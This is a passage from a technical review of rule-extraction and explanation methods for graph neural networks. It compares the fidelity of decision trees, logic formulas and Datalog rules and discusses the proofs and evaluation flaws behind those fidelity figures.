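| BBBP | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 366 | 46 |
| PROTEINS | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 206 | 9 |

The trees were as accurate as the network on five of the six synthetic tasks and 0.01 less accurate on BA-Shapes. The largest drop in accuracy was on Mutagenicity.

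The trees also exposed shortcuts. In one synthetic task, the network must find the nodes of cycles attached to a binary tree. The extracted rule selects nodes whose neighbours have exactly two neighbours, without checking for a cycle. This works because almost no node outside the cycles has exactly two neighbours, but the rule would also label the middle of a long chain as part of a cycle. In BA-2Motifs, where each graph contains either a house shape or a cycle, the rule classifies a graph as "house" if at least five nodes are in a certain state and as "cycle" otherwise. An importance map for a graph with a cycle therefore highlights only one of the cycle's nodes, which would look like a faulty explanation without the tree.

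Müller and colleagues report that the method has difficulty when there are many input features. Their example is Cora, a network of scientific papers in which 1,433 features record which words occur in each paper. They found it hard to fit a tree to the small network that turns these features into a first state. A tree tests one feature at a time, while a neural network can add up weak evidence from hundreds of words. Even a majority vote among eleven yes-or-no features needs a tree with 923 decision nodes, and Müller and colleagues capped each tree at 100 nodes. GraphChef, the successor from 2024, also places decision trees inside the message-passing steps.

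### Pruning towards the labels

Pruning replaces a decision node and everything below it with a single answer. Müller and colleagues begin with the decision node that handles the fewest data points. They keep a replacement if the whole model's accuracy on validation data doesn't fall and its training accuracy doesn't drop below its validation accuracy. They repeat this until no more nodes can be replaced, and call the result lossless.

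Both accuracies compare the trees with the labels in the dataset, not with the network. Suppose a branch handles ten validation graphs that all belong to class 0, and the network wrongly assigns four of them to class 1. A branch that copies the network classifies six graphs correctly and agrees with the network on all ten. If pruning replaces the branch with the answer 0, the tree classifies all ten correctly but agrees with the network on only six. The procedure accepts this change, although it removes the part of the tree that described the network's errors.

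Something like this may have happened on BBBP. When Müller and colleagues used only the training set to decide what to prune, the trees' test accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.84, slightly above the network's 0.83. These differences are within the variation between splits, so they are weak evidence. On Mutagenicity, the accuracies of the pruned trees and the network differ by 0.05, so the two must disagree on at least 5% of the test molecules, and possibly on many more.

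To explain the network rather than replace it, one could run the same procedure with the network's predictions in place of the labels. The result would still be fitted only to the network's final outputs, not its intermediate states.

### Formulas for whole predictions

A reader of these trees still has to follow every step. Other methods look for one logical formula per class, such as "the molecule contains A but not B". These formulas combine statements about parts of a graph, called concepts or predicates, and the methods differ mainly in how they choose these statements.

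GLGExplainer (2023) first uses another method to highlight an important subgraph in each training graph. It converts these subgraphs to vectors, groups the vectors into clusters and learns a formula over the clusters. Each concept in the formula is a region in a vector space, which people can't read, so GLGExplainer shows the user one subgraph from near the centre of each cluster.

In *GRAPHTRAIL* (2024), Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues measured how much a formula's agreement with the network drops when each cluster is replaced by the one subgraph displayed for it. On Mutagenicity, the formula over clusters agreed with the network on 62% of molecules, and the formula over displayed subgraphs agreed on 53%. On BAMultiShapes, a synthetic dataset, agreement fell from 48% to zero. The clusters contained subgraphs with very different structures, so one example could not represent the rest.

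GraphTrail, Armgaan and colleagues' own method, uses computation trees as concepts. A node's computation tree starts with the node at its root and adds a level of neighbours for each layer of the network. A message-passing network always gives two nodes with the same tree the same vector, so nothing else in the neighbourhood can affect that vector. Using trees also makes the search manageable, because a graph with n nodes has at most n different computation trees but can have 2ⁿ subgraphs.

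GraphTrail then ranks the trees by Shapley value, which is a tree's average effect on the network's performance when it is added to different sets of other trees. The method keeps the highest-ranked trees and searches for a short formula that combines them using "and", "or", "not" and "exclusive or" to match the network's predictions as often as possible. Because the Shapley values measure performance against the correct labels, not the network's predictions, a tree that matters only for the network's mistakes could be dropped before the search begins. Armgaan and colleagues report fidelities of 87% on BAMultiShapes and 72% on Mutagenicity.

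Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced LogicXGNN in *Extracting Interpretable Logic Rules from Graph Neural Networks* and later revised the method. Its predicates have two parts. The first is the shape of a node's neighbourhood, without any features. The second is whether certain entries of the node's final hidden vector exceed certain thresholds. A decision tree fitted to the vectors of whole graphs selects the entries and thresholds. A predicate is true for a graph if at least one node matches both parts.

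To build the rule, LogicXGNN lists which predicates hold in each training graph and fits another decision tree to this list. Each path through the tree is a conjunction of predicates, and joining the paths for one class with "or" gives the formula for that class. Because hidden vectors are unreadable, a final set of trees translates the predicates into input features. For example, one translated predicate requires exactly one oxygen atom at a certain position in the neighbourhood.

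### Fidelity on actual graphs

Geng and colleagues introduced data-grounded fidelity in the revised LogicXGNN paper (ICLR 2026) to test formulas in the form that users see. They search each test graph for the subgraphs in the final explanation and, for LogicXGNN, also apply the translated feature rules. They then evaluate the formula and compare its result with the network's prediction. A graph that satisfies the formulas for both classes, or for neither, counts as a disagreement, so a method can score below 50% on a two-class task.

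Their results, in percent, average three runs. NCI1 contains molecules labelled by anticancer activity, and each graph in IMDB shows which actors appeared together.

| Dataset | GLGExplainer, concepts | GLGExplainer, graphs | GraphTrail, concepts | GraphTrail, graphs | LogicXGNN, graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 57.5 | 31.1 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 82.7 |
| BBBP | 52.5 | no rules | 97.2 | 50.0 | 85.3 |
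| Mutagenicity | 62.2 | 39.0 | 73.9 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| NCI1 | 58.1 | 9.6 | 68.7 | 60.0 | 73.8 |
| IMDB | 53.5 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 35.4 | 74.2 |

(The 66% for Mutagenicity that the same paper's introduction describes as GraphTrail's concept-space fidelity matches the figure for actual graphs here.)

GraphTrail scored 50.0% on BBBP in every run because none of its subgraphs for this dataset was chemically valid, so none could occur in a real molecule. A formula that requires an impossible subgraph is false for every molecule. Data-grounded fidelity weights the classes to correct for unequal sizes, and if both classes carry equal weight, a constant answer scores exactly 50%. Similarly, much of GraphTrail's 65.9% on Mutagenicity comes from molecules that count as explained only because the formula doesn't match them.

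The fall from 97.2% to 50.0% probably overstates the problem a little. Armgaan and colleagues' measure counts every graph equally. If a network assigns 90% of the graphs to one class, a rule that always predicts that class has a fidelity of 90% by their measure and 50% by the weighted one.

A programming error also causes part of the failure. Geng and colleagues traced the impossible molecules to a function that combines two copies of a computation tree, one with atom types and one with node numbers. The function matches nodes by their position in each copy's list, so when the two lists are in different orders, it attaches atom types to the wrong nodes. A comment in the published code marks the step as incorrect.

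Different subgraphs can have the same computation tree, an ambiguity that Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge and that fixing the error would not remove. For example, every node in a ring of three or six identical atoms has exactly two neighbours, so all their trees are the same. For each tree, GraphTrail displays whichever matching subgraph is most common in the data. Replacing it with another matching subgraph would not change the formula's fidelity in concept space, but a chemist would draw a different conclusion from a ring of three than from a ring of six.

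LogicXGNN avoids both problems by taking its subgraphs from real training graphs. It scores highest of the three methods on actual graphs in every dataset, but it still disagrees with the network on 15% to 26% of the weighted test data. Geng and colleagues report the best result over several tree depths, which would make the scores somewhat too high if they chose the depth on the test data.

### Is LogicXGNN a functional equivalent?

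In the first version of their paper, Geng and colleagues described LogicXGNN as the first interpretable, rule-based "functional equivalent" of graph neural networks and reported that its rules can outperform the network. These claims can't both be true of the same rules and network, because functions that agree on every input have the same accuracy.

On BAMultiShapes, the rules classified 180 of the 200 test graphs correctly (90.0%) and the network 161 (80.5%). They must have disagreed on at least 19 graphs, so fidelity can be at most 90.5%. On AIDS, a dataset of molecules labelled by activity against HIV, the rules had an accuracy of 94.3% and the network 81.2%, so fidelity can be at most 86.9%.

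The construction helps explain how the rules outperformed the network. Both versions of LogicXGNN build their formulas only from training graphs that the network classifies correctly. On those graphs the label and the prediction are the same, so the tree's training data contains none of the network's errors. The revised version fits the earlier tree, which selects the thresholds, to the network's predictions instead of the labels. This brings the predicates closer to the network, but the formulas are still not fitted directly to its errors.

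In the BAMultiShapes dataset, a graph belongs to class 1 if it contains two of three shapes (a house, a wheel and a grid). Geng and colleagues report in their revised paper that LogicXGNN recovers this rule completely at a tree depth of 10. But the network they were explaining had an accuracy of 80.5%, so a rule that always gives the correct label agrees with it on only 80.5% of the graphs. Recovering the true rule is a good result for someone studying the data, but the rule doesn't accurately describe the network.

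The first version's introductory example contains a smaller slip of the same kind. For a network trained on five tiny graphs, LogicXGNN extracts the rule that a graph belongs to class 1 if some node has exactly two neighbours. The paper then restates this rule as "the graph has a cycle", which it describes as closer to human observation. Both rules fit all five graphs, but they disagree on a path of three nodes, where the middle node has two neighbours and there is no cycle. At most one of the rules can therefore match the network.

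In the revised evaluation, the rules no longer beat the networks on the molecule datasets. The rules' accuracy was 78.1% on BBBP (compared with 80.9% for the network), 68.7% on Mutagenicity (78.7%) and 63.6% on NCI1 (70.6%). The comparison is approximate because the rules' accuracies are class-weighted and the networks' may not be.

### Rules about single nodes

Searching for repeated subgraphs works for molecules, which are small and have few atom types, but in a citation network with hundreds of features per paper, hardly any neighbourhood occurs twice. *GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, September 2025) proposes a method for such graphs that uses typical nodes instead of recurring subgraphs.

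GnnXemplar first selects these typical nodes, called exemplars. A node is a good exemplar if many nodes with the same predicted class have it among their nearest neighbours in the space of hidden vectors. The method picks exemplars one at a time, always choosing the one that covers the most uncovered nodes. A large language model then writes a short Python function that should return "true" for the nodes an exemplar represents and "false" for others. The model receives the cases where the function failed, revises the function, and finally translates it into English. The formula for a class joins the rules for its exemplars with "or". Its predicates can concern a node's features, its number of neighbours, or the mix of classes around it.

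Fidelity ranged from 78% to 93% on eight datasets. GLGExplainer produced no formula on three of them, because the surrogate model it trains first either failed to match the network or could not be turned into logic. It ran out of memory on three larger datasets.

One of GnnXemplar's rules revealed an error in the network. In a dataset of users of a question-answering website, inactive users are mostly connected to active ones, but according to the extracted rule they are connected to other inactive users. Armgaan and colleagues checked the network's predictions and found that it labelled the neighbours of inactive users as inactive too. The rule therefore described the network's behaviour correctly, as an explanation should, even though it did not match the website.

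The same example shows a limit of these rules. The classes in "the mix of classes around it" are the network's own predictions for the neighbouring nodes, so nobody can apply the rule to a new graph without running the network first. A rule such as "a paper belongs to Neural Networks if most of its neighbours do" can also have high fidelity without explaining how the network classified the neighbours. If the network swapped two classes throughout the graph, a rule that copies the majority of the neighbours would fit just as well.

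Armgaan and colleagues also showed 60 people the same explanations as text and as drawings of subgraphs. The participants preferred the text in 200 of 300 comparisons, but their preference is weak evidence of whether the text helped them predict the network's behaviour.

### Minimal sufficient explanations

Cavalcante and Rocha's *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (August 2026) starts from guaranteed explanations of single predictions. It uses simplified graph convolutions (SGCs), which are networks with no non-linear function between the message-passing steps. Each class score is therefore a weighted sum over all words in the papers near a node, which makes exact calculations easy.

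For each node v, the method looks for an abductive explanation, a minimal set of words at particular nodes that is enough to fix the prediction. Let δ be the amount that one word at one node adds to the lead of the predicted class over a rival. For a set S of words, the smallest possible lead is

lead(S) = sum of δ over words in S + sum of min(0, δ) over all other words present

The second sum assumes the worst case, in which every other word that helps the predicted class disappears and every word that hurts it stays. S is sufficient if the predicted class's lead over every rival is at least zero. The method starts with all words present and tries removing each in turn, restoring it if the set would no longer be sufficient. The guarantee covers removing other words, but not adding new ones.

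These explanations can be long. On Cora, the median is 32 words and the mean 67. On PubMed, a larger citation network, the median is 292 and the longest explanation has 45,288. Cavalcante and Rocha therefore summarise them with predicates of the form "word j appears in the explanation of v, at a node k edges away", and fit a decision tree of depth 12 that predicts the network's output from these predicates. They ran LogicXGNN on the same networks:

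| Dataset | Classes | Fidelity | Rules | LogicXGNN, fidelity | LogicXGNN, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes | 4 | 100% | 6 | 100% | 4 |
| Cora | 7 | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 6 | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 3 | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

Cavalcante and Rocha point out that the guarantee doesn't carry over to these global rules. There is also a problem with what the fidelity measures, because the predicates test whether a word occurs in the explanation rather than near the node, and computing the explanation requires knowing the network's prediction.

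For example, a network might classify papers as biology or computing, and one paper's surroundings might contain "gene", "cell" and "software". If "gene" and "cell" each add 1 to biology's lead and "software" subtracts 1, the lead is 1 and the network predicts biology. The method can remove "gene" from the explanation because "cell" still balances "software" and a lead of zero is sufficient. It can't then remove "cell", but it can remove "software", which contributes −1 whether or not it is in the explanation. This leaves only "cell" in the explanation.

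With two classes, an explanation never keeps a word that counts against the predicted class, because removing that word changes nothing in the formula. Every remaining word therefore identifies the predicted class. For example, the rule "if 'cell' is in the explanation, the class is biology" has no exceptions, even though the network may assign many papers containing "cell" to computing. With more classes, each word in an explanation still rules out at least the class for which it has the lowest weight. In PubMed, which has three classes, each word leaves at most two possible classes.

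High fidelity is therefore partly a result of how the predicates are built. The rules may be good summaries of which words matter, but the table doesn't show how well someone could predict the network's output from the graph alone. A better test would use predicates such as "word j occurs k edges away", which anyone can check without the network. A similar problem complicates the comparison with LogicXGNN, because one part of its predicates comes from the network's hidden vectors, though a finished explanation reveals the network's answer more directly than those vectors do.

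### Concepts that change with the sample

Armgaan and colleagues found that GLGExplainer's formula for the same network changed considerably with the choice of training graphs. The formula depends on subgraphs highlighted in individual graphs, so a different sample produces different candidates for concepts. A reader can't know which of the resulting formulas to believe. The original evaluation also made the method look better than it was. Armgaan and colleagues found test data among the training data for Mutagenicity, and Geng and colleagues found code that left out graphs with unusual or very simple explanations.

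GraphTrail's subgraphs also vary with the random seed, as its developers confirmed to Geng and colleagues, while its fidelity stays about the same. Even so, the resulting formulas may make different predictions. Two formulas that each agree with a two-class network on 72% of graphs can disagree with each other on up to 56%, if they are never wrong on the same graph.

Geng and colleagues measured stability as the number of subgraphs appearing in all three runs, divided by the largest number in any run. LogicXGNN scored 67% on Mutagenicity and 60% on BBBP, compared with 38% and 20% for GraphTrail. LogicXGNN was almost perfectly stable with simpler rules of about three predicates per class, so the researchers used longer rules to make the test harder.

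These figures don't isolate the effect of the explanation method, because each run also trained a new network. LogicXGNN is deterministic, so it returns the same rules for the same network and data. Its shortfalls of 33% and 40% may reflect real differences between the networks, in which case a faithful method should return different rules. A cleaner test would keep one network and vary only the graphs used for extraction.

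### High scores that say little

Some explanations score well because the network's behaviour is trivial. On BAMultiShapes, two types of network reached only 47.5% accuracy, and LogicXGNN matched both with 100% fidelity. A two-class network with that accuracy has probably learned to give every graph the same answer, which a rule with no conditions can reproduce. The explanation is correct, but its fidelity isn't comparable to 83% for a network that distinguishes the classes.

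Conversely, a sensible explanation can get the lowest possible score. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* proves that for some tasks, a minimal subgraph that is enough to determine the class has zero faithfulness. Faithfulness here is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, so it is zero if either is zero. Suppose a network outputs "yes" exactly when a graph contains a red node. In a graph with two red nodes, one of them is sufficient for a "yes", but deleting it doesn't change the output because the other remains, so its necessity is zero. The formula "some node is red" matches this network on every graph, even though the subgraph that illustrates it has zero faithfulness.

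Some graph networks select their own explanation, a weighting of the edges, and base their prediction on it. If the selected subgraph contains everything relevant to the decision, the network should select the same edges when run again on that subgraph. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) reports that existing networks of this type often fail this test. On datasets where people have marked the correct explanation, the important edges stay fairly stable between runs, and most changes affect unimportant edges. A single run doesn't show which selected edges the network would drop in a second run.

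## Rules guaranteed to hold on every graph

The fidelity of a fitted formula depends on the graphs in the test set. For some networks, one can instead prove that a rule is sound, meaning that on any graph the network predicts everything the rule derives. Most of this work concerns knowledge graphs.

### Knowledge graphs and Datalog

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts about entities. Some facts give an entity a property, such as Novel(The Idiot), and others relate two entities, such as Author(Dostoevsky, The Idiot). Knowledge graphs are usually incomplete, so people train graph neural networks to predict the missing facts. Datalog is a language of if-then rules that derive new facts from old ones. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs*, give this example:

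Author(x, y) ∧ Author(x, z) ∧ Likes(y) → Recommend(z)

The variables x, y and z stand for any entities. If a user likes *Crime and Punishment*, the rule recommends *The Idiot*, because Dostoevsky wrote both.

The Datalog rules in this section contain no negation, so their conditions can require a fact to be present but never absent. If the conditions hold in a graph, they still hold after adding more facts. A set of such rules can therefore be equivalent only to a network that never loses a prediction when someone adds facts. Many networks lack this property. For example, a network might predict that a bird can fly until someone adds the fact that it is a penguin.

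### Monotonic networks

Tena Cucala and colleagues secured this property by restricting the weights. Each layer of their monotonic networks computes

h′(v) = σ( A h(v) + sum over edge types c of B(c) · max{ h(u) : u is a c-neighbour of v } + b )

where the maximum is taken separately in each component. All entries of the matrices A and B(c) are zero or positive, while the constants in b may be negative. The function σ, for instance ReLU, never decreases as its input grows. After the last layer, the network predicts a fact if the corresponding number reaches a threshold.

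Adding a fact changes an input from 0 to 1 or adds neighbours, and neither change can lower a maximum. Non-negative weights and σ preserve this from layer to layer, so no output can decrease, and every predicted fact stays predicted. A single negative weight can break this argument, because a larger input then lowers the result. One can train a network with only non-negative weights by setting all negative weights to zero after every training step.

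To store predicted relations between entities, the networks have an additional node for each ordered pair of entities that occur together in a fact. The node for the pair (a, b) is connected only to the nodes for a, b and the reversed pair (b, a), each by its own type of edge. These networks can't predict a relation between two entities that share no fact, so they can't learn that a relation is transitive, as in R(x, y) ∧ R(y, z) → R(x, z).

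### Testing a rule on its smallest graphs

To test a rule on a monotonic network, one replaces each variable with a different new entity, builds a graph from the rule's conditions alone, and runs the network on it. The rule is sound if the network predicts the conclusion; otherwise, this graph is a counterexample. Any other graph that satisfies the conditions contains the same facts, perhaps with some entities merged, and may contain more. Neither change can remove the prediction, since adding facts to a monotonic network's input never removes one, and a maximum stays the same when two equal neighbours become one.

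Sums are different. Suppose a network predicts P for every node with at least two marked neighbours, and consider the rule

E(x, y) ∧ Marked(y) ∧ E(x, z) ∧ Marked(z) → P(x)

When x, y and z stand for three different entities, x has two marked neighbours and the network predicts P. But y and z can also stand for the same entity. Then x has only one marked neighbour and the network does not predict P, so the rule is unsound. Adding the condition y ≠ z makes it sound.

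In *From monotonic graph neural networks to datalog and back* (2026), Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues therefore run networks with sum aggregation on one small graph for each permitted way of merging the rule's variables. In the corrected rule, x can be different from both its neighbours, y and z, or the same as one of them. Since y and z are interchangeable, merging x with either gives the same case, so two graphs are enough.

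They also prove that for each network that uses a sum with non-negative weights, there is a number k such that adding up only the k largest values among the neighbours gives the same predictions on every graph. In the example k is 2, because a third marked neighbour can't change the prediction. This resembles bounded counting, although the network has no built-in limit.

### From one rule to a complete set

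Tena Cucala and colleagues proved in 2022 that a network with maximum aggregation is equivalent to a finite set of rules. The conditions of each rule form a tree, or two trees if the rule is about a pair. Each tree has limited branching, and its depth is at most the number of layers in the network. In principle, one can list all candidate rules, test each and keep those that pass.

There are too many candidate rules to test them all, so the researchers tested only those with one or two conditions. For one version of FB15K-237, a benchmark of general facts, they still found 8,464 sound rules with one condition and 82,003 with two, which is too many for anyone to read. For one version of WN18RR, which relates English words, they found only 19 and 3. The short rules missed few of the networks' correct predictions, as recall fell by only 1.6% on average. Some are obviously sensible, such as the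 rule that if x is a sibling of y, then y is a sibling of x.

It is more practical to explain one prediction at a time. A trivial method would take all the facts in the graph as conditions, which gives a sound but useless rule. The algorithm from 2026 works backwards through the layers and keeps only the facts that contributed to the prediction. In one example, a node's score for property U₂ is 0.05 if the node has property U₁, plus 1 for each neighbour with U₁, and the threshold is 0.5. For a node with U₁ and two neighbours, one of which has U₁, the algorithm returns

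U₁(x) ∧ E(x, y) ∧ U₁(y) → U₂(x)

The rule leaves out the other neighbour, which contributed nothing. One can also drop U₁(x), because the score is still 1 without it. Tena Cucala and colleagues report that, in their experiments, such shortening reduced rules from up to a few dozen conditions to about four or fewer. They also extracted complete equivalent programs for several networks.

### When added neighbours break a rule

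Most networks in use have negative weights. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) studied relational graph convolutional networks (R-GCNs), which are popular for knowledge graphs and have separate weights for each type of edge. They asked which of an R-GCN's predictions behave monotonically even though the network as a whole may not.

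The analysis classifies channels, which are the individual entries of a node's vector. Each channel of the last layer corresponds to one kind of predicted fact.

- A channel is safe if its value depends only on non-negative weights, all the way back to the input.
- A channel is increasing if adding facts can never lower its value.
- A channel of the last layer is unbounded if a suitable set of added neighbours can push its score down without limit.

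Every safe channel is either increasing or stable (unchanged when facts are added). An increasing channel isn't always safe, because two negative weights can cancel. For example, a channel that computes ReLU(1 − number of marked neighbours) can only fall as facts are added. If the next layer computes 2 minus this value, the result can only rise. The test on the smallest graphs works for all increasing and stable channels, but it can give a wrong answer for others.

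Consider a network in which a node's score for P is 2 if the node has property U and 0 otherwise, minus 0.5 for each marked neighbour. The threshold is 1. For a node with U, this gives:

| Marked neighbours | Score | P predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 1.5 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | 0.5 | no |

The rule U(x) → P(x) passes the test on its smallest graph, where the node has no neighbours, and it also holds with two marked neighbours, but it fails with three. Adding conditions doesn't help. For example, a rule that also requires two marked neighbours still applies to a node with three.

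Let s be the score on a rule's smallest graph and t the threshold, and suppose each added neighbour of some kind lowers the score by w. After n additions the score is s − wn, which is below t once n exceeds (s − t)/w. Adding neighbours removes no facts, so the rule's conditions still hold and the enlarged graph is a counterexample. This argument works for every rule about that channel, however many conditions the rule has.

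In a network with two layers, the proof adds one new neighbour to the node in question and attaches n further nodes to that neighbour. Let y list the properties of these n nodes as 0s and 1s, and let B₁ and B₂ be the neighbour weights of the two layers for the chosen edge types. Once n is large enough, each further node changes the score for P by the entry for P in

B₂ · ReLU( B₁ y )

If this entry is negative for some choice of y and edge types, the channel is unbounded. There are usually too many choices to try them all, so Morris and colleagues sampled 1,000 at random. A channel for which they found no negative entry may still be unbounded.

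A network with an unbounded channel can still follow a simple rule. The network in the table predicts P exactly when a node has U and at most two marked neighbours. Datalog without negation can't express "at most two", but a table that counts neighbours up to b = 3 can. The theorem therefore excludes sound rules without negation but leaves other readable descriptions possible.

The result also depends on the aggregation. The original R-GCN can divide each sum by the number of neighbours, while Morris and colleagues assume undivided sums. If the example network subtracted 0.5 times the share of marked neighbours, the score of a node with U could never fall below 1.5, so U(x) → P(x) would hold on every graph.

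### High accuracy without a sound rule

Morris and colleagues trained two-layer networks on three standard benchmarks and on datasets with known rules, with ten random seeds each. They created the datasets with known rules by applying simple rules to WN18RR and FB15K-237 and adding the conclusions to the data. The "hierarchy" rules have the form R(x, y) → S(x, y), and the "symmetry" rules have the form R(x, y) → R(y, x). The "large hierarchy" datasets contain many more conclusions of hierarchy rules, to make those rules as easy as possible to learn.

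| Dataset | Accuracy, unrestricted | Accuracy, non-negative weights | Known rules sound, non-negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, hierarchy | 98.87% | 98.75% | 100% |
| WN18RR, symmetry | 98.95% | 100% | 100% |
| WN18RR, large hierarchy | 99.66% | 99.67% | 98% |
| FB15K-237, hierarchy | 92.21% | 97.47% | 54% |
| FB15K-237, symmetry | 94.03% | 98.11% | 91% |
| FB15K-237, large hierarchy | 98.87% | 99.67% | 52% |

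In the unrestricted networks, every output channel was unbounded on every dataset, so no Datalog rule was sound for any of them. Even for a network with 99.66% accuracy on data generated mostly by one-condition rules, none of those rules held on all graphs. Many of them did hold for the networks with non-negative weights, which usually had equal or better accuracy. When a known rule wasn't sound for a non-negative network, it failed on one of the smallest graphs to which the rule applies.

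Non-negative weights are a poor fit for data with exceptions. Morris and colleagues also mixed hierarchy rules with rules of the form R(x, y) ∧ ¬S(y, z) → T(x, y), in which ¬ means "not". They tried a compromise that, after each pass through the training data, sets the smallest weights to zero until more than a chosen percentage of output channels are increasing or stable. On WN18RR this gave:

| Training | Accuracy | Unbounded output channels | Known rules without negation that are sound |
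|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 89.0% | 100% | 0% |
| More than 0% increasing or stable | 79.5% | 91% | 0% |
| More than 25% | 71.1% | 73% | 8% |
| More than 50% | 69.6% | 45% | 30% |
| No negative weights | 66.9% | 0% | 52% |

Accuracy fell by almost ten percentage points at the first step, even though WN18RR has 11 relations and "more than 0%" therefore requires only one monotonic output channel. This is probably because all output channels share the first layer, so setting its weights to zero for one relation also affects the others.

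The size of the trade-off depends on the data. This dataset contains exceptions by design, and its negative examples penalise networks that miss them. On the three standard benchmarks, networks without negative weights had higher test accuracy than unrestricted ones, for example 91.9% against 60.4% on NELLv1. Part of that difference comes from the threshold, which was chosen with little usable validation data. On a validation measure that doesn't depend on one threshold, the unrestricted networks scored slightly better on two of the three benchmarks.

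### Would the counterexamples ever occur?

Someone who uses a network on real databases may not care whether a rule fails on an artificial graph. If each marked neighbour in the example subtracted 0.001 instead of 0.5, the rule U(x) → P(x) would hold with 1,000 marked neighbours and fail with 1,001. The channel is unbounded in both versions, so classifying it as unbounded isn't enough to tell whether a rule fails on ordinary graphs or only on extreme ones.

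Some counterexamples are graphs that no database can produce. The proof attaches a new neighbour to the node in question, but in the link-prediction experiments this node represents a pair of entities (a, b) and always has the same three neighbours. New facts about a can still give a's own node any number of neighbours, and these influence the pair's node in the second layer. The negative result therefore probably still holds for most relations, but random choices of properties and edge types don't show this. A stricter test would add only nodes and edges that some database can produce.

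Testing whether a rule holds on all realistic graphs requires first specifying which graphs are realistic. The specification could limit how many facts of each type an entity can have, and state which facts can occur together. In the example, the rule is safe if no node has more than two marked neighbours, or if nodes with U never have marked neighbours. With a fixed limit on the number of neighbours, Sälzer and Lange's method can decide such questions in principle. But the limit has to be high enough for the best-connected entity, and a country in a knowledge graph can have thousands of links.

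A guarantee must also specify whether the rule holds on every realistic graph or only on most of them. The weaker guarantee requires a probability distribution over graphs, and testing the rule on a sample from that distribution is again a measurement of fidelity.

The two standards can give very different counts. In 2022, Tena Cucala and colleagues took 2,812 rules that AnyBURL, a program that finds rules directly in data, had produced for one version of FB15K-237. For 1,371 of these rules, their monotonic network predicted everything the rule derived on the test graph. Only 252 of the 2,812 had the tree shape described above, and 72 of those were sound on every graph. The comparison is rough, because the 1,371 include rules of other shapes. They can also include rules whose conditions never occur in the test graph, because such rules derive nothing that the network could fail to predict.

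Morris and colleagues name relaxed definitions of soundness as future work.

### Averages over neighbours

Non-negative weights are not enough if a network averages over a node's neighbours, because adding neighbours can lower the average. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) gives the example of a network that predicts U for a node if at least half of its neighbours have U. Each new neighbour without U lowers that share. First-order logic cannot express "at least half", so no set of first-order rules is equivalent to this network.

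Individual rules can still be sound. Morris and Horrocks prove that every sound rule built from "and", "or" and "at least n neighbours such that ..." follows from very simple sound rules, whose conditions concern only the node's own properties and whether it has at least one neighbour through a given type of edge.

To prove this, suppose the rule "whoever advises at least three graduate students is a professor" is sound for such a network. If a person advises three graduate students and m blank advisees, about whom the graph contains no other facts, the rule still applies, so the network must predict "professor" for every m. As m grows, the blank advisees dilute the graduate students' contribution, and the average approaches that of a person with a single blank advisee. That person's score therefore can't be below the threshold either, so the simpler rule "whoever advises anyone is a professor"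 is also sound. The argument requires the network to predict a fact when the score exactly equals the threshold; otherwise, the simpler rule could fail.

To test each of these simple rules, it is enough to use one small graph containing a node with the required properties and one blank neighbour connected to it by all the required types of edge. For the networks on WN18RR, a rule combines one of 11 possible conclusions with any subset of 15 possible conditions. That gives 11 × 2¹⁵ = 360,448 rules, few enough to check them all.

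Restricting the weights had mixed effects on accuracy averaged over five seeds. LUBM describes a fictional university and is the only dataset here whose targets are properties of single entities.

| Dataset | Unrestricted | Non-negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| LUBM | 97.1% | 91.5% |
| WN18RR, hierarchy | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| WN18RR, symmetry | 99.4% | 100% |
| WN18RR, hierarchy with exceptions | 86.2% | 71.6% |
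| FB237v1 | 68.7% | 71.8% |
| WN18RRv1 | 93.7% | 95.5% |
| NELLv1 | 75.2% | 93.4% |

On the symmetry dataset, Morris and Horrocks found an average of only 0.4 sound rules per network, despite perfect accuracy. They attribute this to the restricted form that sound rules can take. For link prediction, they conclude that every sound rule without negation follows from rules about a single ordered pair, such as R(x, y) ∧ S(x, y) → T(x, y), so symmetry rules cannot be sound.

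This conclusion is too strong for actual databases. Edges between reversed pairs connect the node for (b, a) only to the node for (a, b), so no other neighbours along these edges can dilute the signal from (a, b). A network that gives these edges a weight of 1 and has a threshold of 1 predicts R(b, a) from R(a, b) in every database. The symmetry rule fails only on graphs in which a pair has several reversed pairs, and no database produces such a graph. The low count is therefore weak evidence that the networks failed to learn symmetry.

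A sound rule describes the network correctly but can still make no sense. On LUBM, each network had an average of two sound rules with no conditions, and on FB237v1 the average was 29. One of the LUBM rules was that everything is a publication. Publications in LUBM have no incoming edges, so the network apparently learned to predict "publication" for a node about which it receives no information. Because the weights are non-negative, further information can't reverse this prediction. Another network learned that all graduate students are research assistants. These rules reveal errors that an accuracy of 91.5% would not.

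Morris and Horrocks can also construct a sound rule for any single prediction. The rule describes the node's surroundings up to as many steps away as the network has layers. It must also limit the number of neighbours at each step, because extra neighbours could dilute the average, and this limit requires negation.

On LUBM, these explanations had 25 conditions on average, and one for a university department had 1,914. When the researchers first looked for a simple rule that covered the prediction, the average fell to 11. Simple rules covered all but about 22 of the 1,990 correct positive predictions per network, so a few very long explanations account for much of that average. Morris and Horrocks suggest that maximum or sum aggregation may be preferable when rules must be provably sound.
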